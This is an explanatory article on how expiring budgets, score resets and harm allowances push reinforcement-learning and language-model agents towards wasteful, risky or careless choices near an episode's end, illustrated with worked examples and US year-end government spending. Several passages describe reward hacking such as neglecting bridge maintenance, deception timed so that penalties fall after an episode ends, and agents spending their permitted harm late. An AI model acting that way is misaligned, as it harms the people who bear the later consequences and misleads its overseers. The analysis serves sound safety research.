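# How expiring budgets and score resets change what AI agents do near the end of an episode

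## What it means for a resource to expire at the end of an episode

An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Developers often train and use agents in bounded runs called episodes. The end of an episode usually resets the budget, the score or the count of errors, and sometimes the whole simulated world. The agent's objective, the quantity its training or instructions direct it to maximise, normally doesn't include anything after that point. This may change the agent's behaviour shortly before the end in ways its designers would not want.

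Suppose a company gives a purchasing agent a $1,000 budget for office supplies, tells it to obtain as much useful stock as it can that day, and cancels any unspent budget at midnight. By 11 p.m. the agent has bought everything on the list for $700. A supplier then offers a pallet of printer paper for $300. The company's cupboards are full, and it would get perhaps $30 of use out of the paper. Under the objective as written, the agent should buy the paper, because $30 of stock is better than none, but the company would much rather have its $300 next week.

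Arrangements like this are close to commercial use. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes a traveller who sets a budget and lets an agent arrange flights and hotels, and an agent that buys concert tickets under rules its user set beforehand. Such agents usually run on a language model. *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which the model calls tools in a loop and chooses each call based on the task and what has happened so far.

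### Return, terminal value and the cliff

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical *reward*. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a cleaning robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The *state* is the situation the agent is in. For the purchasing agent, that means the money left, the goods already bought, the offers on the table and the time. An *action* is whatever it can do next, such as buying or waiting, and its *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which rewards count. If the horizon is $H$ steps, the *return* from step $t$ onwards is the sum of the rewards still to come:

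$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_H$$

The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) computes values backwards from the last step, starting with a value of zero for everything after step $H$. Zero is correct for a task that really does stop at $H$, but it is wrong by $300 for the office supplies. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) makes the general point that the agent's objective "does not go beyond the time limit".

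A designer can write in something other than zero. *Terminal value* is the worth that the objective assigns to the state in which an episode ends, leftover resources included. With $F$ for terminal value, the return becomes

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_H + F(s_{H+1})$$

where $s_{H+1}$ is the final state. A *terminal value cliff* is a sudden fall, at the end of an episode, in what the objective says a resource or a consequence is worth, while its real worth continues. Real worth here means worth to the people who set the task. Just before midnight the objective still credits the $300 with whatever it could buy. Just after, it credits the money with nothing, although the company's bank balance is no different.

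Even an inexact $F$ can prevent some bad purchases. Suppose each leftover dollar scored $k$ dollars. The agent would turn down the paper if $300k$ exceeded 30, which is true for any $k$ above 0.1. A $300 offer worth $200 to the company is also a bad deal, but stopping it takes a $k$ above two thirds.

The same behaviour occurs without machine learning. Schmidt (2025), in *On long-duration storage, weather uncertainty and limited foresight*, modelled a European electricity system over twelve monthly stages and noted that, without a further restriction, the planner would empty the energy stores "greedily" before the end of the last stage. Schmidt therefore let the planner choose the starting level and heavily penalised ending at any other level, but conceded that this only roughly approximates what stored energy is worth afterwards. Energy modellers call the general problem "end effects", which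 *Optimising for the long game* (2025) defines as distortions that make a model's choices more short-sighted the closer it comes to the end of its horizon.

A small change in scoring can determine whether a resource becomes worthless when an episode ends. Vending-Bench is a test in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine business. The Decoder reported that the original version measured success by net worth, the sum of cash and the value of unsold products. The second version runs for a simulated year, and its headline score is the money balance on the last day, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Drinks left unsold on the last day therefore add to the score only in the original version. In the second version, a model that stopped restocking near the end of the year would be playing well, even if it left the machine empty for the next operator.

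### Four things that can expire

An expiring budget gives an agent a reason to dump leftover money on things of little use, but expiry alone does not produce dumping. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, trained an agent to maintain three simulated bridges for 20 years on a budget that reloaded every four years, with no carry-over. Gross then gave the trained policy false information about its place in the four-year cycle and calculated how likely it was to run the budget down to zero. If the agent had learned to spend freely before a reload, false information that a reload was imminent should have raised that probability. It stayed below one in a million, about as low as at the start of a cycle. One likely reason is that every unit spent lowered the reward, even when the money was about to expire. The measure also registers only a completely empty budget, so it misses a moderate rise in spending.

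The expiring resource can be an allowance for errors or harm. Early in an episode, the agent has a reason to be careful even within its allowance, because an error now may leave no room for one later. That reason fades near the end, so the agent naturally becomes less careful. Limits on averages work the same way. *Fine-Tuning Autobidders with Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an agent that bids for advertising space and must get as many clicks as possible within a total budget, while keeping the average cost per click over the whole campaign under a cap. If the cap is $1 and the agent has bought 800 clicks at 80 cents, it can pay up to $1.80 each for the next 200 and still comply. An advertiser may not mind this, but a similar monthly limit on average medication errors per patient could expose patients at the end of the month to more errors.

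Progress towards a target expires at the end of an episode when the reward is a *threshold reward*, one that depends only on whether the agent reaches the target by then. An agent that would otherwise miss the target loses no reward by gambling, so it should gamble. Pardo and colleagues built a small example in which a car earns a reward of 1 if it reaches an exit nine places ahead in time, and 0 otherwise. Waiting in the queue moves the car forward half the time. Overtaking works 80% of the time but carries a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. With one place to go and ten steps left, waiting succeeds 99.9% of the time. With one step left, waiting succeeds 50% of the time and overtaking 80%. The risk of a collision carries no extra penalty because the objective scores a collision and a late arrival both as zero, though a real passenger would consider the collision worse.

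The fourth thing that can expire is the agent's exposure to later consequences. In another of Pardo and colleagues' examples, the agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives it a reward of -1 on every later step. The best policy is to wait until the final step and then jump, because the penalties fall outside the episode. Deception has this structure whenever the reward depends on what an overseer believes now and the penalty depends on what the overseer finds out later. Neglect has it too. Upkeep reduces the reward of Gross's bridge agent every year, but a failure after year 20 does not. When Gross altered the agent's calendar so that it always acted as if it were in the last four years, the probability of a bridge failing within the 20 years rose from 3.55% to 7.5%. This result comes from a single training run with invented deterioration rates,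 and the altered calendar may simply have disrupted the policy by pairing late dates with nearly new bridges. Still, the agent seems to have responded to the expiry of its exposure to later consequences even though it ignored the expiry of its budget, which is a good reason to test the four kinds of expiry separately.

### Surplus and shortage

The purchasing agent with $300 and a finished list has an *expiring surplus*, a resource that is about to become worthless to it. If it instead had $40 left at eleven o'clock and still needed a $90 toner cartridge, it would face a *shortage*, meaning too little time, money or computation to finish the task properly. Both situations can occur in the last hour, so someone who noted only that the agent behaved oddly then could not tell which one it was in.

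Economists would distinguish a surplus from a shortage by the *shadow price* of money, which is how much the best achievable total reward would rise if the agent had one more dollar. In a surplus it is close to zero, because another dollar would only buy more paper. In a shortage it is high, because $50 more would complete the list. A surplus therefore encourages loose spending, while a shortage encourages thrift, skipped checks, a cheap substitute, or a false report that the job is done. A bigger budget fixes the shortage but enlarges the surplus, and letting money carry over to the next day does little for an agent that has none left.

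An experiment on scarcity is therefore weak evidence about how a model treats a surplus that is about to expire, and vice versa. If a language model gives worse answers as its computation runs out, the experiment shows how it copes with scarcity, or perhaps only that the task no longer fits in the remaining computation. It doesn't show what the same model would do with a large allowance left over.

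Some tasks combine a time limit with a limited budget, so an agent's behaviour alone doesn't show which one it is responding to. In a supply-chain task from *BAGEN* (2026), an episode lasts 11 steps by default, goods bring in revenue four to six steps after the decision to produce them, and the episode stops early if cash falls below minus $200,000. If a model stops production at step 8, the reason may be that the revenue would arrive after the episode ends, or that the model is short of cash. Running the same position with more cash, and then with more steps, would distinguish the two explanations.

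An agent can respond to either condition only if it can detect that condition. A *time-aware agent* observes how much of the episode remains, and some designers now also tell agents how much money remains. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes training in which each task has a randomly drawn budget, and the agent's input states both the original amount and what is left. In two of the test environments, the agent can also end the episode by declaring the task complete, so it can stop with money left over instead of dumping it.

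### Discounting and reward hacking

Discounting can also make an agent short-sighted, even when no end is coming. Many objectives multiply a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Chen and colleagues call $1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective horizon. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 100 steps, and a reward loses half its weight after about 69. The weight falls smoothly and is always measured from the agent's current step. If the environment's rules stay the same and no end is coming, the best policy can therefore ignore the date, and the agent discounts future rewards as much on the first day as on the hundredth. A finite episode needs no discount, because its rewards already add up to a finite number, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) lists avoiding this short-term bias as an advantage of the finite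 form. Pardo and colleagues note that in practice researchers often keep a discount anyway, and an agent may then respond to both the discount and the approaching end. The two effects can be told apart by putting the agent in the same state with different amounts of time left, since discounting alone should make no difference to its behaviour between those cases.

Reward hacking is harder to separate from *end-of-horizon distortion*, an unwanted change in behaviour caused by the approaching end of an episode, because the two categories overlap. Reward hacking means scoring well by a route that the designer did not intend. Dharna and colleagues sort their cases into agents that satisfy the literal wording of a reward and agents that break constraints their developers thought were firm. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, also includes under-investment in qualities that nobody measures. The neglected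 bridges fit that description, and Gross calls the neglect a form of reward hacking. But a cleaning robot that hides clutter in a cupboard will do so at any point in an episode, whereas an end-of-horizon distortion depends on how much time is left. The distortion also takes no ingenuity, since Schmidt's planner would drain its stores by solving the stated problem correctly.

### When using everything up is correct

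Suppose the $1,000 in the opening case were a voucher that expired at midnight for the company as well as for the agent. The agent would buy the same paper at the same hour, and it would be right to, because $30 of paper is better than an expired voucher. The value the objective places on the money drops to zero at midnight, and so does the money's real worth, so there is no cliff. Because the agent spends the same way in both cases, telling them apart requires knowing what happens to unspent money after midnight.

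In advertising, leftover money can have negative terminal value. Gamrani and Pham (2026), in *Media Trading with Censored Auction Prices*, model an agency that bids for advertising space with a client's money over a fixed campaign. Because the client expects the agency to spend the budget, their objective subtracts a penalty for money left at the end, such as the square of the leftover sum. *HALO* (2025), a paper on a similar bidding system, reports as a success that the system spent around 99% of the budget. Neither the penalty nor the near-complete spending is a distortion if the client wants the money spent.

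The client's interests may differ from the agency's. In Gamrani and Pham's model, the agency also earns a margin on every purchase. A client who could take back the unspent money might prefer a refund to a last hour of poor advertisements. For that client, the same penalty would increase the loss in the budget's value at the deadline. Because the penalty grows with the square of the unspent amount, ten times the leftover brings a hundred times the penalty, which adds to the pressure to spend. Judging the agent's late spending therefore requires specifying whose interests the objective is meant to serve.

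The same doubt can arise when no money is involved. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to travel as far as possible in 300 steps, and the time-aware version learned to throw itself forward just before the limit. That is good technique if the task is a race, but if the limit was only a *truncation*, a stop imposed from outside on a task that has not ended, the robot has been trained to fall over partway through its task.

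## Why the best policy changes as the end approaches

The one-legged robot that threw itself forward just before step 300 had found a good policy for its objective. The reasoning behind its dive also covers leftover money and unused permission to make errors. It has four premises:

1. The objective gives no value to anything after the end of the episode.
2. The agent knows how much time is left, or can infer it.
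3. Some actions bring a gain now and a cost later, if only because they use up something the agent could have used later.
4. The agent optimises well enough to notice.

If all four are true, then as the end approaches, some action's bad effects will come after the episode ends, while its benefits still come before. The best policy is to avoid that action early on and take it near the end. This change is a distortion only if somebody still suffers the bad effects after the episode ends.

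### Three chances to spend one unit

*Backward induction* finds the best policy by starting at the last step, where the agent has no later steps to consider, and working back. Suppose an agent has one unit of budget and three steps. Each step offers one project, which uses the whole unit and is worth either 4 or 0.2 with equal probability. The agent sees the current project's value but not the values of later ones, and a unit left over after the third step is worth nothing.

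At step 3, refusing would leave the agent with a worthless unit, so it should accept any project worth more than 0. An agent that reaches step 3 with its unit can therefore expect 2.1, the average of the two offers.

If the agent refuses a project at step 2, it keeps the unit for step 3, where the unit is worth 2.1 on average. It should therefore accept a project worth 4 and refuse one worth 0.2. Each kind of project appears half the time, so a unit at the start of step 2 is worth the average of 4 and 2.1, which is 3.05.

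At step 1, the agent compares the offer with 3.05. It again accepts the good project and refuses the poor one. Its expected reward for the whole episode is half of 4 plus half of 3.05, or 3.525.

The acceptance thresholds are thus 3.05, 2.1 and 0. The agent buys the poor project only at the last step, if all three offers were poor, which happens in one episode out of eight.

The thresholds are shadow prices. Write $V_t(b)$ for the expected reward from step $t$ onwards with $b$ units in hand. The agent should accept a project worth $x$ when

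$$x \ge V_{t+1}(b) - V_{t+1}(b-1)$$

The right-hand side is how much a saved unit will add to the agent's total after the current offer has gone. It falls with each step because there are fewer chances left to spend the unit on a good project: two at step 1, one at step 2 and none at step 3.

A falling threshold doesn't always change behaviour. The threshold drops from 3.05 at step 1 to 2.1 at step 2, but the agent acts the same way at both steps because neither project's value is between those numbers. A surprise offer worth 2.5 would reveal the drop, since the agent would refuse it at step 1 and accept it at step 2. A tester who offered only very good and very bad projects would see no change in behaviour until the last step.

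In a longer episode, the threshold falls mostly near the end. With $n$ steps left after the current one, the threshold is $4 - 1.9/2^{n-1}$, which stays above 3.99 until $n$ drops below 9. For most of a 100-step episode, the agent therefore behaves almost as if the episode had no end.

An agent with a larger budget starts spending loosely earlier. The table shows the minimum value at which the agent will buy a project, for each number of units it has left. The agent can still buy only one project per step.

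| Units in hand | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.05 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that still has two units at step 2 buys any project it is offered, because it can use only one unit at step 3. An agent that starts with three units buys everything from the beginning. The agent's threshold, the lowest project value it will accept, falls to zero once skipping a project would certainly leave a unit unused. If a leftover unit is worth 1 to the budget's owner, every poor project bought this way loses the owner 0.8. Scoring leftover units at 1 would keep the threshold from falling below 1.

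*Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the best policy generally depends on the time when all episodes have the same fixed length. Guin and Bhatnagar (2022), in *A Policy Gradient Approach for Finite Horizon Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, extended this to agents that must also respect a constraint. Earlier work on such agents had mostly assumed that the task never ends. Our example would be an exception if every project were worth 4, because the agent would then buy the first one regardless of the time left.

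### Agents with and without a clock

Pardo and colleagues showed in 2018 that agents learn such policies by trial and error. They objected that researchers often trained agents under a time limit that the agents could not observe. They compared two versions of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The standard version received only the usual observations, while the time-aware version also received the time remaining, scaled to between -1 and 1.

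In the Last Moment problem, an agent should jump into a trap only on the final step. Jumping with $k$ steps left, counting the current one, earns $2-k$ in total, so jumping two or more steps early gives a negative total. A time-aware agent can learn to wait. For a time-unaware agent without memory, every step before the jump looks the same, so in an episode of three steps or more its best policy is never to jump. In this case, the agent's not knowing the time protects whoever would have to deal with the trap afterwards.

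The Queue of Cars adds chance: waiting advances the car with probability 50%, and overtaking with probability 80% but with a 10% risk of a crash. Let $P(n,k)$ be the best achievable chance of reaching the exit from $n$ places away with $k$ steps left. Leaving discounting aside, overtaking is the better choice when

$$0.8\,P(n-1,k-1) + 0.1\,P(n,k-1) > 0.5\,P(n-1,k-1) + 0.5\,P(n,k-1)$$

which simplifies to $P(n,k-1) < \tfrac{3}{4}P(n-1,k-1)$. The driver should take the risk when failing to advance would cut its chance of arriving by more than a quarter. One place from the exit, that is true only on the last step. Two places away, it becomes true when three steps remain.

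The time-aware agent learned to adapt its overtaking to both its position and the time left. The standard agent could only learn a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves for each position, and the mixture differed between training runs with different random seeds. The pressure on this driver comes from a shortage of time combined with a threshold reward, not from a surplus it needs to use up.

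In the Hopper task, the standard version of the one-legged robot didn't learn to dive. But when later rewards counted as much as immediate ones, it also had trouble learning to hop, and sometimes learned to stand still and collect the small reward for staying upright.

In a pole-balancing task, the time-aware agent's estimate of its future reward fell as the end of the episode approached, as backward induction predicts. The standard agent learned roughly one average estimate for the whole episode.

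Across 19 simulated control tasks, agents that knew the time performed significantly better than standard agents, which did not. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two often performed equally well early in training, and the standard agents fell behind later, partly because better agents reached the time limit more often. This suggests that effects near the end could grow with competence, since a robot that usually falls over at step 50 has little chance to learn what earns reward at step 1,000.

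These small networks learned each task from scratch, and the time limit was part of the objective. The results show that ordinary training can produce end-of-episode policies, but they are much weaker evidence about a language model that only reads a deadline in its instructions.

### Where the argument can fail

The premise that nothing after the end has value concerns the objective the agent actually pursues, which for a language model may differ from the score described in the task. A model that has learned from many other tasks to treat a user's money as belonging to the user might leave it unspent at midnight, even if its instructions give leftover money no value. The threshold would then stop falling once it reached the value the model placed on the money. Training can also make an agent account for rewards after the end. When Pardo and colleagues included an estimate of the rewards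 beyond the time limit, a technique known as bootstrapping, their robot learned to keep hopping for a million steps.

The argument also stops applying if the time is hidden from the agent, and in the budget example this lowers the expected reward only slightly. An agent that can't tell the three steps apart does best by always refusing the poor project. Its expected reward is then 3.5 instead of 3.525, and in one episode out of eight it finishes with its unit unspent. If that unit is really worth more than 0.2 to its owner, the owner prefers the agent that can't see the time.

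In other tasks, an agent that ignores the time limit does worse. Pardo and colleagues built a grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20, in which each move earned a reward of -1, standing still earned 0, and an episode lasted three steps. The time-aware agent walked to the nearest goal if it could get there in time and otherwise stayed put. The time-unaware agent always set off, even towards goals it couldn't reach. This happened because it updated its value estimates as though the episode would continue after most moves, and as though it would end after the final one, although the cells looked the same to it in both cases. Averaging these conflicting updates gave some value to goals that were out of reach.

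An agent may also work out the time without being told. If every episode has the same length, it can count its steps. It may also remember earlier observations, or see something that changes steadily, such as the distance it has travelled. A budget can serve as a clock too. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, a budget that counts turns falls by exactly one each turn, so the agent can see the maximum number of turns it has left. A budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes, is a rougher clock because turns differ in length.

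An agent that can see the date may rely on it heavily. Gross measured how strongly small changes in each of seven inputs affected the choices of the bridge-maintenance agent. The planning year had the highest average sensitivity at 2.5, just ahead of the position in the four-year budget cycle at 2.4. The condition of the first bridge scored 2.1 and the remaining budget 1.5. Sensitivity to the year varied greatly between situations, so the agent may have relied on the year in only some of them.

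The argument assumes that an action's benefit comes now and its downside later, so it doesn't apply when the whole downside is immediate. When Gross charged the bridge agent for everything it spent, the agent no longer had a reason to spend pointlessly, but it had a stronger reason to skip maintenance near the end, because skipping saves money immediately and the failure comes later. The argument therefore has to be applied to each action separately.

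The same agent shows how an imperfect optimiser can learn only part of the best policy for the end of an episode. In Gross's setup, the step that completes the 20 years gives no reward whatever the agent does, so the year before is the last one in which saving money can increase the reward. A bridge that receives no maintenance worsens by at most one level a year, so unless some bridge is already one level from failure, the best choice in that year is to do nothing to any of them. The trained agent never chose this in any of the 27,856 situations that Gross examined. (This counts what the agent chose, because the simulator substituted doing nothing whenever the agent chose something it couldn't afford.) However, the agent did let the bridges deteriorate more when Gross always told it that the end was near.

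How much the agent can gain probably matters too. In the budget example, buying the poor project at the last step adds 0.025 to an expected reward of 3.525, or about 0.7%. A learning algorithm that works from noisy returns could easily miss a gain that small. A weak agent that behaves well near the end may just not have found the profitable alternative yet, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how a stronger agent with the same objective would behave.

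### When the budget is almost gone

In the cases so far, a resource lost value because the agent had too few chances left to use it. An agent that has nearly run out of a resource can change its behaviour near the end for a different reason. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses agents whose budget rises and falls with their rewards. When the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop, so it can't lose more than it has. Economists call this limited liability.

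Such an agent has a reason to be cautious, because if it stops early it misses all later rewards. It also has a reason to take risks, because its liability is limited and somebody else bears any loss larger than its budget. As the end approaches, the agent has less future reward to lose and so less reason to be cautious, but its losses are still capped.

Their example is an assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. If satisfaction reaches zero, the user leaves. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always adds 1. A moderate answer adds 10 with 90% probability and subtracts 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. An extremely detailed answer adds 10 with 95% probability and subtracts 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. But with one round left and a satisfaction of 10, the assistant can lose at most 10 with either answer. The moderate answer then averages 8 and the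 extremely detailed one averages 9, so the assistant picks the extremely detailed one.

In the last round, the assistant prefers the extreme answer at satisfaction levels up to 50, where both answers are worth 7 to it. Raising the penalty for the worst outcome from 100 to 1,000 wouldn't help, because an assistant with 10 to lose would still lose only 10.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved more general versions of both effects. Close enough to the end, an agent with a small enough budget considers only how good and how likely the good outcomes are, and ignores how bad the others might be. An agent with a large enough budget picks the action with the highest expected reward, and the budget it needs to do this shrinks as the end approaches. An agent with a large budget may thus become more faithful to its principal near the end, because it no longer gives up expected reward to survive. The proofs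 assume that the agent optimises perfectly, knows all the probabilities and has a single resource, so how far they apply to trained agents is an empirical question.

### Allowances of permitted harm

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer limits how much harm an agent may cause while it pursues its reward. The harm may be spending time in a dangerous area or driving too close to other cars. The agent's incentive to use up its remaining allowance near the end depends on whether the limit applies to each episode separately or to the average over many episodes.

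With a limit $d$ on the average, the agent maximises its expected reward $R$ while keeping the expected harm $C$ at or below $d$. The usual method turns the limit into a price. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R - \lambda C]$$

and training adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ until the average harm is within the limit. The multiplier is the shadow price of the allowance. At the solution it is the same at the first step and the last, however much harm the agent has already done in the current episode. If the agent would stay within the limit anyway, the price is zero, but it is zero throughout and not just near the end.

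The budget example also applies if the agent chooses between shortcuts that each cause one unit of harm and gain either 4 or 0.2. Suppose there are again three steps and the limit is 2 units of harm. With a limit on average harm, the threshold for taking a shortcut is a gain of 0.2 at every step. The agent takes every good shortcut and can take a third of the poor ones within the limit. It has no reason to save the poor ones for late steps, because any timing with the same average harm gives the same score. It gains 6.1 per episode on average. But if it spreads the poor shortcuts evenly across the steps, it causes three units of harm in about 30% of episodes.

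A hard limit of 2 on each episode rules this out, but it lowers the expected gain to 5.625 and changes the thresholds to those in the table. An agent that refuses a poor shortcut at step 1 will accept the same shortcut at step 2 if it still has both units, because it can't use both at step 3. The agent also causes exactly two units of harm in every episode. With a hard limit of 3, causing harm at any step doesn't reduce what the agent can gain later, since no policy could exceed the limit.

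The cap on an advertising campaign's average cost per click is a hard limit, even though it applies to an average, because each campaign has to satisfy it separately.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, built a general method for hard limits. It adds the remaining allowance to what the agent observes. If $z_t$ is the allowance left at step $t$ and $l_t$ the harm at that step, then

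$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - l_t}{\gamma_l}, \qquad z_0 = d$$

where $\gamma_l$ is a discount factor for harm, which they set to 1 in their own experiments. While $z_t$ is at or above zero, the agent faces only the ordinary costs of its task. Once $z_t$ falls below zero, a large penalty replaces them. In one task the penalty was 200 per step, when the ordinary cost lay between 0 and 1.

Harm within the allowance therefore carries no penalty of its own, and an agent that is certain to finish with some allowance left has no reason to avoid it. If the designer would still prefer less harm, the objective does not include that preference.

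The case for hard limits is still strong. Sootla and colleagues trained agents to balance a double pendulum. Under methods based on average limits, the agents complied by being careful from some starting positions and careless from others. The researchers' own method kept the pendulum agents within the allowance, although a few episodes exceeded it in a harder set of navigation tasks.

They also tested hiding the remaining allowance from the agent. On the double pendulum, the agent then left part of the allowance unused and performed worse at its task. On a simpler pendulum, where every episode began from nearly the same position, hiding the allowance made little difference. They explained that the amount left at any given time was similar in every episode. As in the experiments with clocks, an agent has to know what is left before it can deliberately use up the last of it.

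A companion paper, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), argued that agents under average limits often benefit from seeing the allowance as well. In its example, a robot has two safe routes through a hazardous area. The routes cross, and if the robot switches from one to the other at the crossing, it exceeds its limit, so it needs to know how much exposure it has already had. A designer who hides the allowance to prevent late spending may therefore make the agent less safe in the middle of the episode.

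Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, use the remaining harm allowance to decide which actions an agent may take. For each action, they estimate the least harm to be expected from that action and the steps after it. The agent may choose the action only if this estimate fits within the remaining allowance. If episodes have a fixed end, less future harm is unavoidable as the steps run out, so the same remaining allowance permits more actions.

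The simplest version of the method also divides the unspent allowance by the discount factor after each step. At a discount factor of 0.99, an untouched allowance doubles in about 69 steps. This growth is consistent with a constraint that discounts later harm, but it means an agent may do more harm late in a long run, even when the end is not near.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a safety filter whose limit loosens more directly. The filter checks each action of a simulated car and replaces those that are too dangerous. The basic limit for a single step is the remaining allowance divided by the number of steps left. With an allowance of 10 and 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.1. If the car causes no harm, the limit rises to 1 after 90 steps and to 10, the entire allowance, on the last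 step. Dense or changing traffic makes the limit stricter, but it still generally rises as an unused allowance is divided among fewer steps.

Tomashevskiy describes the limit as looser early in an episode and tighter after harm has accumulated, which is correct only for a car that uses its allowance faster than an even pace. For a careful car the limit loosens over time, so good behaviour early on allows a dangerous action at the end. The total never exceeds the allowance, and the filter cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7% in tests. The driving policy in these tests had no information about the filter, so it could not plan around the looser limit. An agent that trained with the filter in place and could see the allowance might learn to do so.

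Language-model agents now have similar checks. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compares a proposed step's estimated tail risk (the risk of rare but severe harm) with the remaining risk budget. The system rejects a step that would exceed the budget, returns to the previous state and has the agent try something else. It allows a step that would use up the budget exactly, then ends the task. The aim is to maximise usefulness within these limits. Unless the measure of usefulness includes risk, an agent with budget to spare near the end has no reason to prefer the safer of two equally useful steps.

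Without a reset, an agent can have reason to save a surplus because it may need it later. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) keeps one running account of compliance for a task that never ends. The penalty is zero while the account is in surplus. Once it is in deficit, the penalty for further violations rises with the size of the deficit, up to a maximum. But the algorithm plans in blocks of fixed length and gives no value to anything after the current block, so near the end of a block its plan can treat a surplus as worthless even though the account carries over into the next one.

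Nobody seems to have measured directly whether trained agents use up an expiring allowance of harm near the end. The main results for Sauté RL, for Brahmanage and Kumar's method and for Tomashevskiy's filter cover whole episodes and don't show when the harm occurred. Some of the totals suggest that agents often leave part of the allowance unused. In three groups of simulated tasks, Brahmanage and Kumar's agents caused on average 57%, 67% and 81% of the harm they were permitted. However, these agents learned from recordings of earlier behaviour and tended to stay close to it, and even when the total was low, most of the harm could have come in the last few steps. Researchers could settle the question with almost no extra work by splitting the harm by the number of steps left and comparing episodes with much and little allowance remaining.

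## Government spending at the end of the fiscal year

Most US government agencies must commit their yearly budgets by 30 September, the end of the federal fiscal year, or return the money to the Treasury. Many other governments have similar rules. Agencies have worked under these rules for decades, and economists can use their contract records to check whether spending becomes looser near the deadline, as backward induction predicts for anyone with an expiring surplus.

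The most detailed check is *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017). It models an agency with an expiring budget, compares the model with US federal contracts, and estimates what the government would gain by letting agencies keep unspent money. Some figures differ slightly in the 2013 working paper of the same title.

### Saving for needs that never arise

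In the model, Congress gives an agency a budget $B$ for a year with two halves. Spending $x_m$ in half $m$ is worth $\alpha_m v(x_m)$. The function $v$ has diminishing returns, so each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. The multiplier $\alpha_m$ measures how pressing the agency's needs are, and something like a flu outbreak would raise it. The agency learns each multiplier only when that half begins, and it loses any money left at the end of the year. In the first half it therefore chooses $x_1$ to maximise

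$$\alpha_1 v(x_1) + \mathbb{E}[\alpha_2]\,v(B - x_1)$$

Suppose the agency has a budget of $100 million, and the multiplier $\alpha$ is equally likely to be 0.5 (a quiet half) or 1.5 (a busy half). If the agency spends $x$ million in a half, the last dollar is worth $50\alpha/x$ dollars. The agency should keep spending in the first half until another dollar would be worth more, on average, in the second. It therefore spends $33.3 million if the first half is quiet and $60 million if it is busy. On average, it spends $46.7 million in the first half and $53.3 million in the second. If it knew in advance that the multiplier would be 1 in both halves, it would spend $50 million in each.

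In the second half the agency spends everything it has left, because its objective gives leftover money no value. If both halves are quiet, it spends $66.7 million in the second, and the last dollar buys something worth 37.5 cents. Liebman and Mahoney call spending wasteful when the last dollar is worth less than its social cost, which is what the public gives up to provide it. If that cost is one dollar, everything after the first $25 million in that half is wasteful. The waste occurs even though Congress set the budget at $100 million, which maximises expected value minus cost with these numbers.

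Liebman and Mahoney proved that the same pattern holds for any distribution of needs and any $v$ with diminishing returns. On average, the agency spends more in the second half and gets less value per dollar.

In this model, the agency values every purchase exactly as Congress does, and the two disagree only about what a leftover dollar is worth. A sharp drop in the value of unspent budget at the end of an episode is therefore enough to cause waste, even when an agent judges the value of each purchase correctly.

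Expiring budgets alone do not explain why agencies spend late. *December fever in public finance* (Eichenauer, 2016) points out that a "use it or lose it" rule gives an agency a reason to spend its whole budget within the year, but the agency could do so in March. In Liebman and Mahoney's model, agencies delay spending because they are uncertain about future needs.

### The last week of September

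Liebman and Mahoney examined 14.6 million federal contracts from the fiscal years 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. The last week of the year accounted for 8.7% of spending, 4.9 times the average of the other weeks. The last month accounted for 16.5%. In every major agency, the last week's share was above the 1.9% that even spending would give. The Department of Transportation had the lowest share, at 3.6%, and the State Department's was 20.4%.

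The rush was largest for purchases that an agency can justify at any time of year. Agencies did 28.6% of their annual spending on building construction in the last week, compared with 18.4% for furniture and only 0.7% for fuel. Federal law allows agencies to buy only what they need for the current year, and ordering next year's petrol three days before the deadline is a standard example of a violation. This suggests that restricting what agencies may buy can prevent late stockpiling where violations are easy to spot, although agencies may spend some of the money on furniture instead.

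Agencies seem to watch the deadline closely. A former procurement officer on the West Coast told Liebman and Mahoney about a call that came at 9 p.m. every 30 September, just after the fiscal year had ended on the East Coast. The caller would ask whether the western office could use its three remaining hours. In the 2013 data, the last day's share of spending on small contracts was 75% higher in the Pacific time zone than in the Eastern. With controls for agency, year and type of purchase, however, the estimate in Liebman and Mahoney's 2017 online appendix was 1.5 times its standard error, so the difference could be due to chance.

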